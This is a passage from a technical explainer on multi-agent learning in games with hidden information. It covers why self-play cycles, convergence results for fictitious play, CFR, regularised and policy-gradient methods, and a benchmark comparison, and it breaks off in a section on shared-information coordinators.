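Suppose the hider chooses heads more often than tails. The guesser starts to call heads more often. This makes heads a bad choice for the hider, who shifts towards tails. The guesser then shifts towards tails too, the hider moves back towards heads, and the cycle starts again.

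The players also get further from equilibrium. The squared distance after a step is (x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)², and the cross terms cancel to leave (1 + η²)(x² + y²). With a step size of η = 0.1, the distance grows by about half a percent per step, a factor of √1.01. Players who start 0.001 from equilibrium are about 0.145 away after 1,000 steps and have circled it nearly 16 times. After about 1,400 steps they reach the edge, where one of them always makes the same choice.

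Each step follows the tangent to a circle around the equilibrium, so it ends outside that circle. Smaller steps reduce this error but do not bring the players any closer to the equilibrium, as the table shows for a start at 0.001.

| How the players update | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps of 0.1, 1,000 times | 0.145 |
| Simultaneous steps of 0.01, 10,000 times | 0.0016 |
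| Simultaneous steps that shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, … | Approaches 0.0019 |
| Alternating steps of 0.1, any number of times | Stays within about 5% of 0.001 |
| Continuous movement, for any length of time | 0.001 |

This example cycles even though its gradients are exact. A better critic would only estimate the same gradients more accurately, so it would not stop the cycling, even if it received the coin and both policies as input.

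### Cycling in continuous time

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that the same thing happens with a large family of learning methods called "follow the regularised leader". In these methods, an action's score is the total it would have earned so far against the opponent's policies. Each player chooses the mix of actions that maximises expected score minus a penalty, called the regulariser, which usually discourages lopsided mixes. One common choice of regulariser makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score, which gives the multiplicative weights method.

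These methods learn very well as measured by regret, which is how much better a player would have done per unit of time with the best fixed policy in hindsight. In continuous time, a player's regret falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the time elapsed, whatever the opponent does. Yet in any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that gives every action a positive probability, the policies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often, from almost every starting point. This property is called Poincaré recurrence.

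The proof has two parts. The first is that learning preserves volume in the space of scores. How fast one player's scores change depends only on the other player's policy. A small region of starting scores may therefore stretch and bend, but its volume stays the same, so it can't shrink to a point.

The second part of the proof shows that the scores, measured as differences between actions, stay bounded because a certain quantity stays constant during learning. For multiplicative weights in matching pennies, this quantity is p(1 − p)q(1 − q), where p and q are the two players' probabilities of choosing heads. It equals 1/16, or 0.0625, at equilibrium. If the hider starts with an even mix and the guesser calls heads 80% of the time, it equals 0.04, so the players can never reach equilibrium. By the time the guesser is back at 50%, the hider has moved to 20% or 80%, and exploitability keeps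 swinging between 0.30 and about 0.45. Since the scores stay bounded and learning preserves volume in the space of scores, Poincaré's recurrence theorem of 1890 implies that, from almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began.

If every equilibrium leaves some actions out, the players gradually drop the actions that no equilibrium uses, then keep moving among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that these methods converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is deterministic. The result holds even if the two players use different regularisers, and the recurrence also occurs in networks of players who each play zero-sum games against their neighbours.

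### Why hidden information matters

In a game like chess, working backwards from the end produces a deterministic solution. A move that is strictly better than the others stays better when the opponent's policy changes slightly, so a learner close to the solution can improve by moving closer. The same is true for the guesser in matching pennies when the coin is visible. Copying the coin is better whatever the hider does, so the gradient keeps pushing the guesser towards copying.

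With hidden information, an equilibrium usually needs at least one player to mix, and a player is willing to mix only between actions that are equally good. At the equilibrium of hidden matching pennies, the guesser earns the same from heads, tails or any mix of the two, so its own payoff gives it no reason to stay at 50%. The hider would exploit any other mix, but the guesser gets no signal of this until the hider changes its strategy.

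Kuhn poker has the same problem. When the second player rarely calls with the queen, the first player gains by bluffing more often with the jack. The second player then gains by calling more often, which makes bluffing a mistake. Once the first player bets only with the king, the second player goes back to folding the queen.

*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) extended the recurrence theorem to games with many moves and hidden information. Each player keeps separate scores at each information set and weights them by the probability that chance and the other players would lead there. The extended theorem covers two-player zero-sum games and some others, provided that players have perfect recall, rewards depend only on what happens in the game and not on the policies, and some equilibrium gives every action at every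 information set a positive probability.

The last condition is strong, and Kuhn poker doesn't meet it, because a player with the king should never fold to a bet. The older theorem still applies if we write Kuhn poker as a payoff table and let each player learn a distribution over its 64 complete plans, but nobody would train a neural network that way. For many real games, then, the theory gives good reason to expect cycling but doesn't strictly prove it. The condition on rewards is more useful because it suggests a cure. Perolat and colleagues restore convergence by adding a term to the reward that depends on the policy, which gives each player its own reason to prefer one mix to another.

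### Chaos with finite steps

Real training proceeds in steps, and this can make its behaviour unpredictable as well as unstable. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, studied multiplicative weights with a fixed step size ε. In continuous time, a cloud of starting scores keeps its volume. With finite steps, the volume grows exponentially. In matching pennies, one step multiplies the area of a very small cloud of score differences by

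1 + 16ε² p(1 − p)q(1 − q),

which is 1 + ε² at the even mix. For ε = 0.1 that is 1% per step, the same rate at which area grows in the gradient example.

A cloud with exponentially growing volume must contain points that move apart exponentially fast. Two training runs that start almost identically can therefore end up with very different scores, which is what chaos means here. Cheung and Piliouras show that the time for a tiny difference to double is at most proportional to 1/ε². Their theorem assumes a sufficiently small step and excludes trivial games in which each player has an action that is best whatever the other does, and it holds only while every action has probability at least δ.

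The cloud's volume can't grow exponentially for ever, though. No score can change by more than ε in one step, so after t steps the cloud must fit inside a box whose volume grows only as a power of t. Cheung and Piliouras conclude that some of the starting points must reach policies where an action's probability falls below δ. They prove the same for steps that shrink in proportion to 1/√t, a schedule often used to minimise regret. Earlier papers by Bailey and Piliouras and by Cheung had shown that multiplicative weights moves away from any equilibrium that uses every action.

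Continuous-time analysis therefore doesn't reliably predict what a program will do. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares three step-by-step learning models that all approach the same continuous process as the steps shrink. Even in symmetric games with two actions per player, their behaviour ranged from convergence to chaos.

### When players use only their own payoffs

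Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved a limit for a much wider class of learning rules than the particular methods above. They call a learning rule uncoupled if the change in a player's policy can depend on everyone's current policies and the player's own payoff function, but not on anyone else's payoff function. This definition doesn't require players to be rational, or even to try to improve.

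One of their proofs uses three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to mismatch player 2, player 2 wants to mismatch player 3, and player 3 wants to mismatch player 1. A mismatch pays player i either 1 or a number aᵢ close to 1, depending on which way round it is. The game always has exactly one equilibrium, and when a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all 1, everybody mixes evenly. The argument has four steps:

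1. Change a₃ slightly. Player 1 must now use a different mix to keep player 3 indifferent, so the equilibrium moves from (½, ½, ½) to (s, ½, ½). Choosing a₃ suitably gives any s near ½.
2. A rule that converges must leave all three players at rest at this new equilibrium.
3. Player 1's rule can't depend on a₃. If player 1 is at rest at (s, ½, ½) in the new game, it must also be at rest there in the original game, where s is the wrong mix. So when player 1 alone drifts away from ½, its own rule does nothing to bring it back.
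4. The same is true of players 2 and 3. In the matrix that describes how small deviations evolve, all the diagonal entries are therefore zero, and so is the sum of the eigenvalues. Stability requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, which would make the sum negative.

So no uncoupled rule converges in both the original game and all the games close to it. The theorem assumes the rule is smooth and deterministic, runs in continuous time and uses no memory beyond the current policies. It also requires small deviations from the equilibrium to die out exponentially, which is the eigenvalue condition in step 4.

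This theorem can still apply under centralised training. A centralised critic that estimates player 1's reward from everyone's actions uses only player 1's payoffs, so the update remains uncoupled. To couple the updates, the trainer would have to use the other players' payoffs when it changes player 1's policy. Hart and Mas-Colell give an extreme example of a coupled rule that converges because it computes the equilibrium before learning starts and then moves every player straight towards it.

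The theorem also allows several other kinds of convergence. In two-player zero-sum games, where each player can infer the other's payoffs from their own, some uncoupled rules do converge. Others converge to correlated equilibria in general games. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that if a game has a deterministic equilibrium, players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find one with probability 1. This is a form of search, however, and the result gives no bound on how long it takes.

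### Games where the equilibria form a loop

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022; journal version 2023), found a game in which no continuous, deterministic rule that depends only on the current policies can have the Nash equilibria as its only long-run behaviour. This is true even of rules that use everyone's payoffs.

Long-run behaviour here means the set of chain recurrent points. A point is chain recurrent if the players can leave it and come back by following the rule with occasional nudges, however small we require the nudges to be. Points at rest and points on a cycle are both chain recurrent. The theorem is that, for one particular two-player game where each player has three actions, no rule has chain recurrent points that are exactly the Nash equilibria.

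The reason is the shape of the equilibrium set. In this game, the equilibria form a closed loop of six segments inside the four-dimensional space of policies, and the loop has a hole that the space lacks. Similarly, we can't slide every point of a disc continuously onto its rim, because some point in the middle must stay behind. If the loop attracts nearby policies, there must also be starting points from which the players never reach it.

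This result is narrower than it may seem. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that a very simple rule reaches an equilibrium from every starting point in every game: pick one equilibrium in advance and go straight to it. In the loop game, this rule fails the stricter definition. If it stops only at the chosen equilibrium, the others are not resting points. If it stops at all of them, small nudges can carry the players round the loop and the rule then takes them back across the middle, so points that are not equilibria become chain recurrent.

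The game is also degenerate, meaning that its payoffs contain numerical coincidences that almost any small change would remove. For non-degenerate games, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that meets the strict definition, again by choosing an equilibrium and moving towards it. But the difficulty remains when approximate equilibria are allowed. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they find numerically that no rule for the loop game has exactly the ε-Nash equilibria as its chain recurrent points, for any ε up to about 0.09. For a suitable ε, the same is true of a whole region of nearby games, most of them non-degenerate, because their approximate equilibria still form a thick ring.

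For non-degenerate games, the remaining obstacle seems to be computation. Going straight to an equilibrium requires finding one first, which is PPAD-hard. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this obstacle is unavoidable. Specifically, they conjecture that if a rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game and each of its steps takes polynomial time, then P = PPAD. This would apply even to rules that take exponentially many steps. They prove it for the rule that goes straight to an equilibrium, but the general conjecture is open, and they give evidence that the usual methods of proof won't settle it.

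These theorems all allow the average of the policies to converge in a two-player zero-sum game. In the gradient example, each step changes the guesser's lean, x, by η times the hider's lean, y. The hider's average lean over T steps is therefore the total change in x divided by ηT. After 1,000 steps of size 0.1, the players are 0.145 from equilibrium, but each one's average lean is less than 0.0015. The average policy is nearly unexploitable even though the latest one is getting worse.

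## Which self-play methods reach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games?

One way to reach equilibrium is to let the players' policies cycle and keep their average. The alternative is to change the rewards during training so that the cycling dies down and the latest policies are good enough to use. Both approaches have convergence proofs for two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall.

### Best responses to past policies

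George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. In each round, each player computes a best response to the average of its opponent's past play. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the exploitability of the average policies falls to zero.

Suppose both players in hidden matching pennies start with heads, and choose heads whenever the two actions are equally good. Each player's policy is deterministic in every round, so the latest pair of policies always has an exploitability of 1. The exploitability of the average policies falls to 0.07 after 100 rounds and 0.007 after 10,000.

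In a game with several moves, the player must average over whole policies, by drawing one past policy at random before the game and following it to the end. By Kuhn's theorem, a single behaviour policy can produce the same distribution of play, but at each information set it must weight each past policy by how likely that policy was to get there. Suppose one old policy reaches an information set 90% of the time and always bets there, while another reaches it 10% of the time and always checks. The average policy should bet there 90% of the time, although the plain average of the two betting probabilities is 50%.

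Double oracle, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, keeps a list of policies for each player. In each round, it computes the payoff of every pair of listed policies and finds an equilibrium of the resulting table, called the metagame. It then adds each player's best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with only rock, each adds paper. The metagame's equilibrium is then for both to play paper every time, so each adds scissors. Once all three actions are listed, the equilibrium is to play each with probability one third, and no best response improves on it.

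If no best response improves on the metagame's equilibrium, that equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. Double oracle always reaches such an equilibrium, because a finite game has finitely many deterministic policies and every earlier round adds a new one. It can take a long time, though, and exploitability may not fall steadily. In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability stays at 1 until the algorithm adds scissors.

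Both methods have versions that use reinforcement learning to approximate best responses in games too large to solve exactly. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), introduced by Heinrich and Silver in 2016, trains two networks for each player. The first learns a best response from recent games. The second approximates the average policy by learning to copy the actions the first has chosen throughout training. This automatically weights past policies by how often they reach each information set, because a policy that rarely reaches one contributes few examples from it. During training, each player follows its best-response network in a small fraction of games (10% by default in the OpenSpiel software library) and its average-policy network in the rest.

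Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), introduced by Lanctot and colleagues in 2017, is the deep-learning version of double oracle. It trains a new network in each round and estimates the metagame's payoffs by playing the stored networks against each other. With 20 policies on each side, the payoff table has 400 entries, and OpenSpiel simulates 1,000 games for each by default.

Fictitious play and double oracle are easy to combine with existing reinforcement learning software, but each round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem to find a new best response. The proofs that they reach equilibrium also assume exact best responses, which a neural network doesn't provide.

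### Regret at each information set

Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) in 2007. It relies on a link between regret and equilibrium that holds for any learning method, and it doesn't need best responses.

Let u(x, y) be player 1's expected reward when the players use policies x and y. Suppose that over T rounds, player 1 earned ū per round on average and each player's average regret was at most ε. Let x̄ and ȳ be the two average policies. Player 1's regret bound implies that no fixed policy x would have earned more than ū + ε per round against the policies that player 2 actually used. Facing those policies in turn is worth the same on average as facing ȳ every time, so

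u(x, ȳ) ≤ ū + ε for every x.

In the same way, player 2's regret bound gives

u(x̄, y) ≥ ū − ε for every y.

Setting y = ȳ shows that u(x̄, ȳ) is at least ū − ε. Player 1 can therefore gain at most (ū + ε) − (ū − ε) = 2ε by switching from x̄, and setting x = x̄ gives the same bound for player 2, so the average policies are a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. Their exploitability is at most ε, because the two players' possible gains sum to at most 2ε.

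Regret matching is a simple rule for keeping regret low in a single repeated decision. After each round t, the player computes, for each action a, the amount rₜ(a) by which the payoff from a would have exceeded the payoff from the player's own mix, and adds it to a running total R(a). In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to R(a), counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, the player can choose any action.

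To see why this works, write R⁺ for the list of totals with the negative ones replaced by zero, and |R⁺|² for the sum of their squares. The new mix is proportional to R⁺, and the average of rₜ(a) under the player's own mix is always zero, since a mix can't beat itself. The cross term in the new sum of squares therefore vanishes:

|R⁺ + rₜ|² = |R⁺|² + |rₜ|².

If rewards span a range Δ and there are A actions, |rₜ|² is at most AΔ². After T rounds, |R⁺|² is at most TAΔ², so no action's total regret exceeds Δ√(AT). Dividing by T gives an average regret of at most Δ√(A/T), whatever the opponent does. Total regret can still grow, as the gradient learners' distance from equilibrium did, but its bound grows only in proportion to √T, so the bound on average regret approaches zero as T increases.

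A game with many decisions needs a separate set of regrets at each information set. CFR measures them with counterfactual values. The counterfactual value of action a at information set I is

v(I, a) = Σ over nodes h in I of [probability that chance and the opponent lead to h] × Q(h, a),

where Q(h, a) is the player's expected reward after taking a at h. The player's own probability of getting there is left out, as if it had steered towards I on purpose.

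Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker holds the queen and faces a bet, and the first player bets the jack with probability j and the king with probability k. The second player's counterfactual values are (2j − 2k)/6 for calling and −(j + k)/6 for folding, which are the terms from the linear program with the signs reversed. If j = ½ and k = 1, calling is worth −0.167 and folding is worth −0.25. A player who calls half the time gets −0.208, so the regret is +0.042 for calling and −0.042 for folding. If this is the first round, the player will call every time in the next one.

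Each iteration of CFR has four steps:

1. Go through the whole tree and compute the counterfactual value of every action under the current policies.
2. At each information set, add each action's regret to its running total.
3. Choose the next policy at each information set by regret matching.
4. Add the current policy to the average, weighted by the player's own probability of reaching each information set.

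Low regret at every information set guarantees low regret in the whole game. The gain from switching to an alternative policy is a sum over the player's information sets. Each term is the local regret of the alternative's choice there, multiplied by the probability that the alternative's own moves lead there. That probability is at most 1, so the player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive local regrets. With N information sets, the average regret is at most ΔN√(A/T), so reducing the error tenfold takes up to 100 times as many iterations.

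In practice CFR converges much faster than this bound implies, and later variants are faster still. CFR+ resets negative regret totals to zero. Discounted CFR shrinks old totals in each round, so early mistakes matter less.

CFR is an extreme case of centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). Training requires every hidden card and both players' probabilities for every move, but each player's average policy uses only that player's information.

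### The cost of sampling

Going through the whole tree is impossible in a large game, so the trainer has to sample. Sampling a complete game takes little compute, but the resulting estimates are noisy at information sets that the player's own moves rarely reach. Suppose an information set lies behind ten of the player's own moves, each with probability ½. Even if the chance and opponent moves always lead towards it, the player reaches it in only one game in 1,024. The counterfactual value leaves this factor out, so an unbiased estimate has to multiply the reward by 1,024 in the games that reach the information set and count the others as zero. This correction is called importance weighting. If the reward is +1 or −1, the estimate from one game has a standard deviation of about 32, and reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 100,000 games.

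A neural network learns poorly from such erratic targets. Deep CFR, which Noam Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids the problem by trying all of one player's actions and sampling only chance events and the opponent's actions. One network learns the regrets and another learns the average policy. Each iteration still visits a number of information sets roughly equal to the square root of the game's size. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) point out in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that this is more than 10²⁰⁰ information sets in the board game Stratego, whose tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes. A single complete game of Stratego visits at most about 4,000 information sets.

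ESCHER, a 2023 method by McAleer and colleagues, also avoids importance weights, but it must explore with a fixed uniform policy. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* notes that this makes it hard to cover the positions that matter.

### Rewards that make play settle

All the methods so far need an average or a mixture of past policies. This is inconvenient for neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their policies, so the trainer has to store many networks or train another one to imitate them all. Regularisation avoids this by making the latest policy converge.

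In matching pennies, the guesser's lean towards heads is x, the hider's is y, and the guesser earns xy. Suppose each player also pays a penalty for straying from the even mix, αx²/2 for the guesser and αy²/2 for the hider. With steps of size η, the updates become

x + η(y − αx) for the guesser, and y − η(x + αy) for the hider.

The cross terms cancel as before, and each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by (1 − ηα)² + η², where η is the step size and α is the penalty strength. With η = 0.1, this factor was 1 + η² = 1.01 without the penalty. With a penalty of α = 0.1, it is 0.99² + 0.01 = 0.9901. Players who have drifted 0.145 from equilibrium return to about 0.001 in 1,000 steps, reversing the drift from 1,000 steps without the penalty.

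Here the penalty strength α must be at least slightly more than half the step size η. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the players still spiral outwards.

Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to any set of actions. At each information set, the new policy is the π that maximises

E[q(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ),

where the expectation is over actions a drawn from π, q(a) is the value of action a, πₜ is the current policy and ρ is a fixed reference policy, the "magnet". KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The first term seeks reward, the second pulls the policy towards the reference, and the third keeps the step small. Solving for the maximum gives

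πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × exp(ηq(a))]^(1/(1+αη)).

Setting α = 0 removes the pull towards ρ and leaves the multiplicative weights update, which cycles. If ρ is uniform, the penalty amounts to a bonus for entropy, or randomness, which policy-gradient software has long offered as a way to encourage exploration.

In matching pennies, the even mix works as a reference because it happens to be the equilibrium. With any other reference, the players settle away from equilibrium. Suppose the guesser's reference is to call heads 80% of the time, a lean of 0.6, and the hider's is the even mix. With α = 0.1, the guesser settles at a lean of 0.006 and the hider at −0.059. The hider then plays heads 47% of the time, and the exploitability is about 0.033. In general, the resting point in this game is about α times as far from equilibrium as the reference is.

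The bias depends on how much the actions at each decision differ in value. In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the king and faces a bet earns 3 more by calling than by folding. A uniform reference with α = 0.1 would make that player fold about once in 10¹³ hands. The bias is larger where the actions are nearly equal in value, which is where an equilibrium policy mixes.

One remedy is to reduce α gradually, but the step size has to shrink with it, which slows learning. With the best step size, the players in matching pennies take about 140 steps to halve their distance from the resting point when α = 0.1, and about 14,000 when α = 0.01.

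The other remedy is to keep replacing the reference policy. Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), developed by Perolat and colleagues, trains until play has nearly settled, makes the resulting policy the new reference, and repeats. In the example, the distance from equilibrium falls from 0.6 to 0.06, then to 0.006 and 0.0006, with α unchanged. The OpenSpiel version has a default strength of 0.2 and sets the schedule for replacing the reference network at 50,000 steps.

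Perolat and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised version of the method that updates continuously and uses exact values. The theory for magnetic mirror descent also requires exact values, and it covers an update that uses counterfactual values. The version people usually run instead uses ordinary action values at each information set, and it has no convergence proof in games with hidden information.

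### What is proved about policy gradients

A policy-gradient learner needs only sampled games, but its expected reward isn't a concave function of its action probabilities, because the chance of any line of play depends on their product. Gradient ascent can therefore get stuck in a poor local optimum. The learner also gets little feedback at information sets that its own policy rarely reaches. Counterfactual values avoid this by leaving out the player's own probability of reaching the information set.

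Liu and colleagues gave the first convergence proof for a policy-gradient method in this setting. Their algorithm, QFR, plays one game per iteration and updates only the information sets that come up, without importance weights. The proof has three main requirements:

- **Exploration.** Every policy keeps a minimum amount of exploration, so that every information set has some chance of coming up.
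- **Learning rates.** Rates are larger for later decisions than for earlier ones. Early choices then change slowly, and later ones can adapt to them.
- **Regularisation.** The penalty at an information set counts in proportion to the probability that all players together reach it. The trainer can measure this penalty by adding it up over the decisions in a sampled game.

Let D be the Bregman divergence between the current policies and the equilibrium of the regularised game. Under these conditions, with learning rates proportional to 1/√T, the average of D over T iterations is at most proportional to 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors and with high probability. At least one of the T policy pairs must therefore have a D no larger than this average. Because D behaves like a squared distance, the bound on the ordinary distance for that pair shrinks only as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16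 times as many games.

This is best-iterate convergence, which is weaker than last-iterate convergence because the good policy pair could appear at any point in training. Liu and colleagues suggest computing exploitability regularly to find that pair, but this is impractical in games too large to search. The target is also the regularised equilibrium, whose exploitability in the original game is at most proportional to the penalty strength τ. The constants depend on the game.

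Kalogiannis and Farina proved in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (2025) that the last iterate can converge in polynomial time. They start from the sequence form, where a player's expected reward is linear, and convert back to action probabilities. If every information set has at least some minimum chance of being reached, the conversion can't stretch distances too much. A policy with almost no gradient must then be almost a best response, so there are no bad local optima. With a suitable regulariser, the gap to the best response is at most a constant times the squared size of the gradient.

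The two players take turns to update, and one uses a much larger step than the other. The faster player stays close to a best response, so the slower one is in effect minimising its own worst case. The theorems make two assumptions about how the players act:

- Every action has at least a small fixed probability at every information set.
- Before each game, each player tosses a biased coin. With probability γ, it picks one of its own information sets at random and plays the moves that lead there, then returns to its policy.

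To reach an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original game, the trainer sets the exploration and the penalty in proportion to ε. The number of iterations is polynomial in the numbers of information sets and actions, 2 to the power of the tree's depth, and the inverse of the smallest chance probability. The number grows as 1/ε¹² if the policy stores its probabilities directly, and as 1/ε¹⁸ if it uses a softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. Halving ε therefore multiplies the first bound by about 4,000 and the second by about 262,000. A third theorem covers the natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step to how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. The theorem gives a bound that grows as 1/ε¹¹, but the iteration count in its proof grows as 1/ε²⁴.

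Kalogiannis and Farina think the rates can be improved. Their main achievement is a polynomial bound for the last policy itself, with no averaging. *Learning Imperfect Information Extensive-form Games with Last-iterate Convergence under Bandit Feedback* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proves a last-iterate rate of k^(−1/8) after k games, up to logarithmic factors, for players who observe only their own rewards. At that rate, halving the error takes about 256 times as many games.

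These theorems apply to policies with separate parameters at each information set. A neural network shares its parameters across millions of information sets, so how well policy gradients work in large games remains an experimental question.

### Tests on games with exact exploitability

Researchers long measured exploitability mainly in very small games. A common one is Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) reports that choosing uniformly at random has an exploitability of 0.46 in Kuhn poker and 2.37 in Leduc. Doing well in a small game depends on numerical precision at a few familiar decisions, whereas a policy for a large game must handle many decisions it has never encountered.

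*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* provides exact exploitability for five much larger games. Four are the classical and "abrupt" versions of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board, played on 3-by-3 boards where players can't see each other's pieces. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again in the classical version and loses the turn in the abrupt one. The fifth game is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice for each player. It has about 15.7 million information sets, because there are 15 different hands and the 20 possible bids allow about a million bidding histories.

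The study compared seven algorithms. Four were specialised methods: NFSP (based on fictitious play), PSRO (double oracle), ESCHER (CFR) and R-NaD. The other three were generic policy-gradient methods: magnetic mirror descent; proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy; and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a relative of PPO that trains its policy and value estimates in separate phases. All seven used networks of the same size and trained for 10 million steps. The study tested 50 settings for each algorithm in each game, running each setting three times, and then ran the best five settings ten more times each, for a total of 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs.

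None of the four specialised methods outperformed the generic policy gradients, which were roughly equal to one another. On the board games, NFSP and R-NaD sometimes came close to or matched the policy gradients but usually did worse, and ESCHER was never competitive. The table gives exploitability for some of the methods on the four board games. The exact solvers ran for 512 iterations, and only the best tenth of PSRO's settings reached the exploitability shown in its column.

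| Game | Information sets | Value to first player | Fictitious play, exact | CFR | Discounted CFR | PSRO, best tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 6.07 million | 1.000 | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 | 0.72 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.33 million | 0.384 | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0010 | 0.75 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 5.99 million | 0.667 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 | 0.79 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.31 million | 0.550 | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 | 0.80 |

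Magnetic mirror descent reached an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. PSRO did far worse, with half of its settings ending at 0.98 or worse in every game, close to the maximum of 1. Training each best response for longer made PSRO's results worse. But when a game is small enough to traverse completely, the deep methods are more than 100 times as exploitable as discounted CFR.

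PSRO found exact equilibria in some runs of Dark Hex. Dark Hex is the only one of the four board games in which the first player has a deterministic policy that always wins, so a single good best response can be enough to reach equilibrium.

Earlier studies may have found PPO so weak because their entropy bonuses were too small. Coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. In matching pennies, too weak a bonus can leave the players cycling, although the coefficients aren't directly comparable.

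The results don't establish a general ranking. The researchers had predicted the outcome, and they tested one version each of NFSP and PSRO, which have dozens of variants. Early experiments suggested that every algorithm would keep improving after 10 million steps. Four of the five games are also very similar, with small boards, no dice or cards, and a reward only at the end. The study does show that a tuned generic method is a serious competitor, and that a comparison against PPO with default settings is not very informative. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* has since used a centralised critic to cut exploitability by more than 15% relative to tuned generic methods.

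### Guarantees and what the trainer must see

The results in the table are for two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall. Their proofs differ in how much of the game the trainer needs access to, which often matters more in practice than the convergence rate.

| Method | Guarantee | Which policy | What the trainer must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Exploitability falls to zero | Average | Enough to compute exact best responses to the opponent's average |
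| Double oracle | Exact equilibrium after finitely many rounds | Mixture of listed policies | The same, plus the payoff of every pair of listed policies |
| NFSP | None with neural networks | Average, learned by imitation | Sampled games |
| PSRO | None with neural networks | Mixture of stored networks | Sampled games between all stored networks |
| CFR | Error at most proportional to 1/√T | Average | The whole tree and both players' policies |
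| Deep CFR | As for CFR, plus the networks' errors | Average, learned by imitation | A simulator that can replay a position with different actions |
| Magnetic mirror descent | Converges to the regularised equilibrium with exact counterfactual values; no proof for the usual version | Last | The whole tree for the proof; sampled games in practice |
| R-NaD | Converges to equilibrium in an idealised form; no proof with neural networks | Last | Exact values for the proof; in practice, sampled games and both players' action probabilities |
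| QFR | Divergence from the regularised equilibrium of order 1/√T | Best, which the trainer must identify | Sampled games and both players' action probabilities |
| Alternating policy gradient | ε-Nash equilibrium in polynomial time | Last | Sampled games, with agreed turns and step sizes |
| PPO and PPG | None | Last | Sampled games |

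## What does information shared among players make possible?

Working backwards from the end fails in most games with hidden information because a player's beliefs depend on the other players' past policies. But if the players share enough of what they see, their beliefs may no longer depend on past policies, and a computer can work backwards. Control engineers developed this method for systems such as communication networks and power grids, where several controllers each see only part of the system.

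### The coordinator

At any stage, we can split each player's history into common information, which all the players know, and private information, which is the rest. In poker, the bets are common and the cards in a player's hand are private. If a company's self-driving cars send each other their sensor records with a short delay, the older records are common and each car's latest readings are private.

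*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) shows how separating common from private information helps a team. Suppose two teammates see a common signal, which is 0 or 1. Each also sees a private signal, again 0 or 1, and then chooses one of two actions. A deterministic policy specifies an action for each of the four combinations of signals a player can see, so each player has 2⁴ = 16 policies and the team has 16² = 256 pairs of policies to compare.

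An imaginary coordinator who sees only the common signal can't tell the players which action to take, because the right action may depend on their private signals. Instead, it gives each player a prescription, which is a rule that assigns an action to each possible private signal. Each player has four possible prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs. The coordinator can find the best pair separately for common signals of 0 and 1, so it compares only 16 + 16 = 32 pairs. This search still finds the best pair of policies, because every pair of policies consists of one pair of prescriptions for each common signal.

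If the players agree on the coordinator's plan in advance, each can work out its own prescription from the common information, so the coordinator doesn't have to exist during play.

In a game with several stages, the coordinator faces a single-player problem with a hidden state. Its actions are the prescriptions, and its observations are the information the players have newly shared. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) describes how engineers had already used variations of this idea for particular patterns of sharing, such as fixed delays and periodic updates.

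### When beliefs don't depend on past policies

*Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) extended the method from teams to games by giving each player its own coordinator. The coordinators all see the common information, and the equilibria of the game among them correspond exactly to those of the original game.

To work backwards, the coordinators need a summary of the current position. The natural choice is the belief about the hidden state and everybody's private information, given the common information. In general, the next belief depends on the current belief π, the two prescriptions γ₁ and γ₂, and the newly shared information z:

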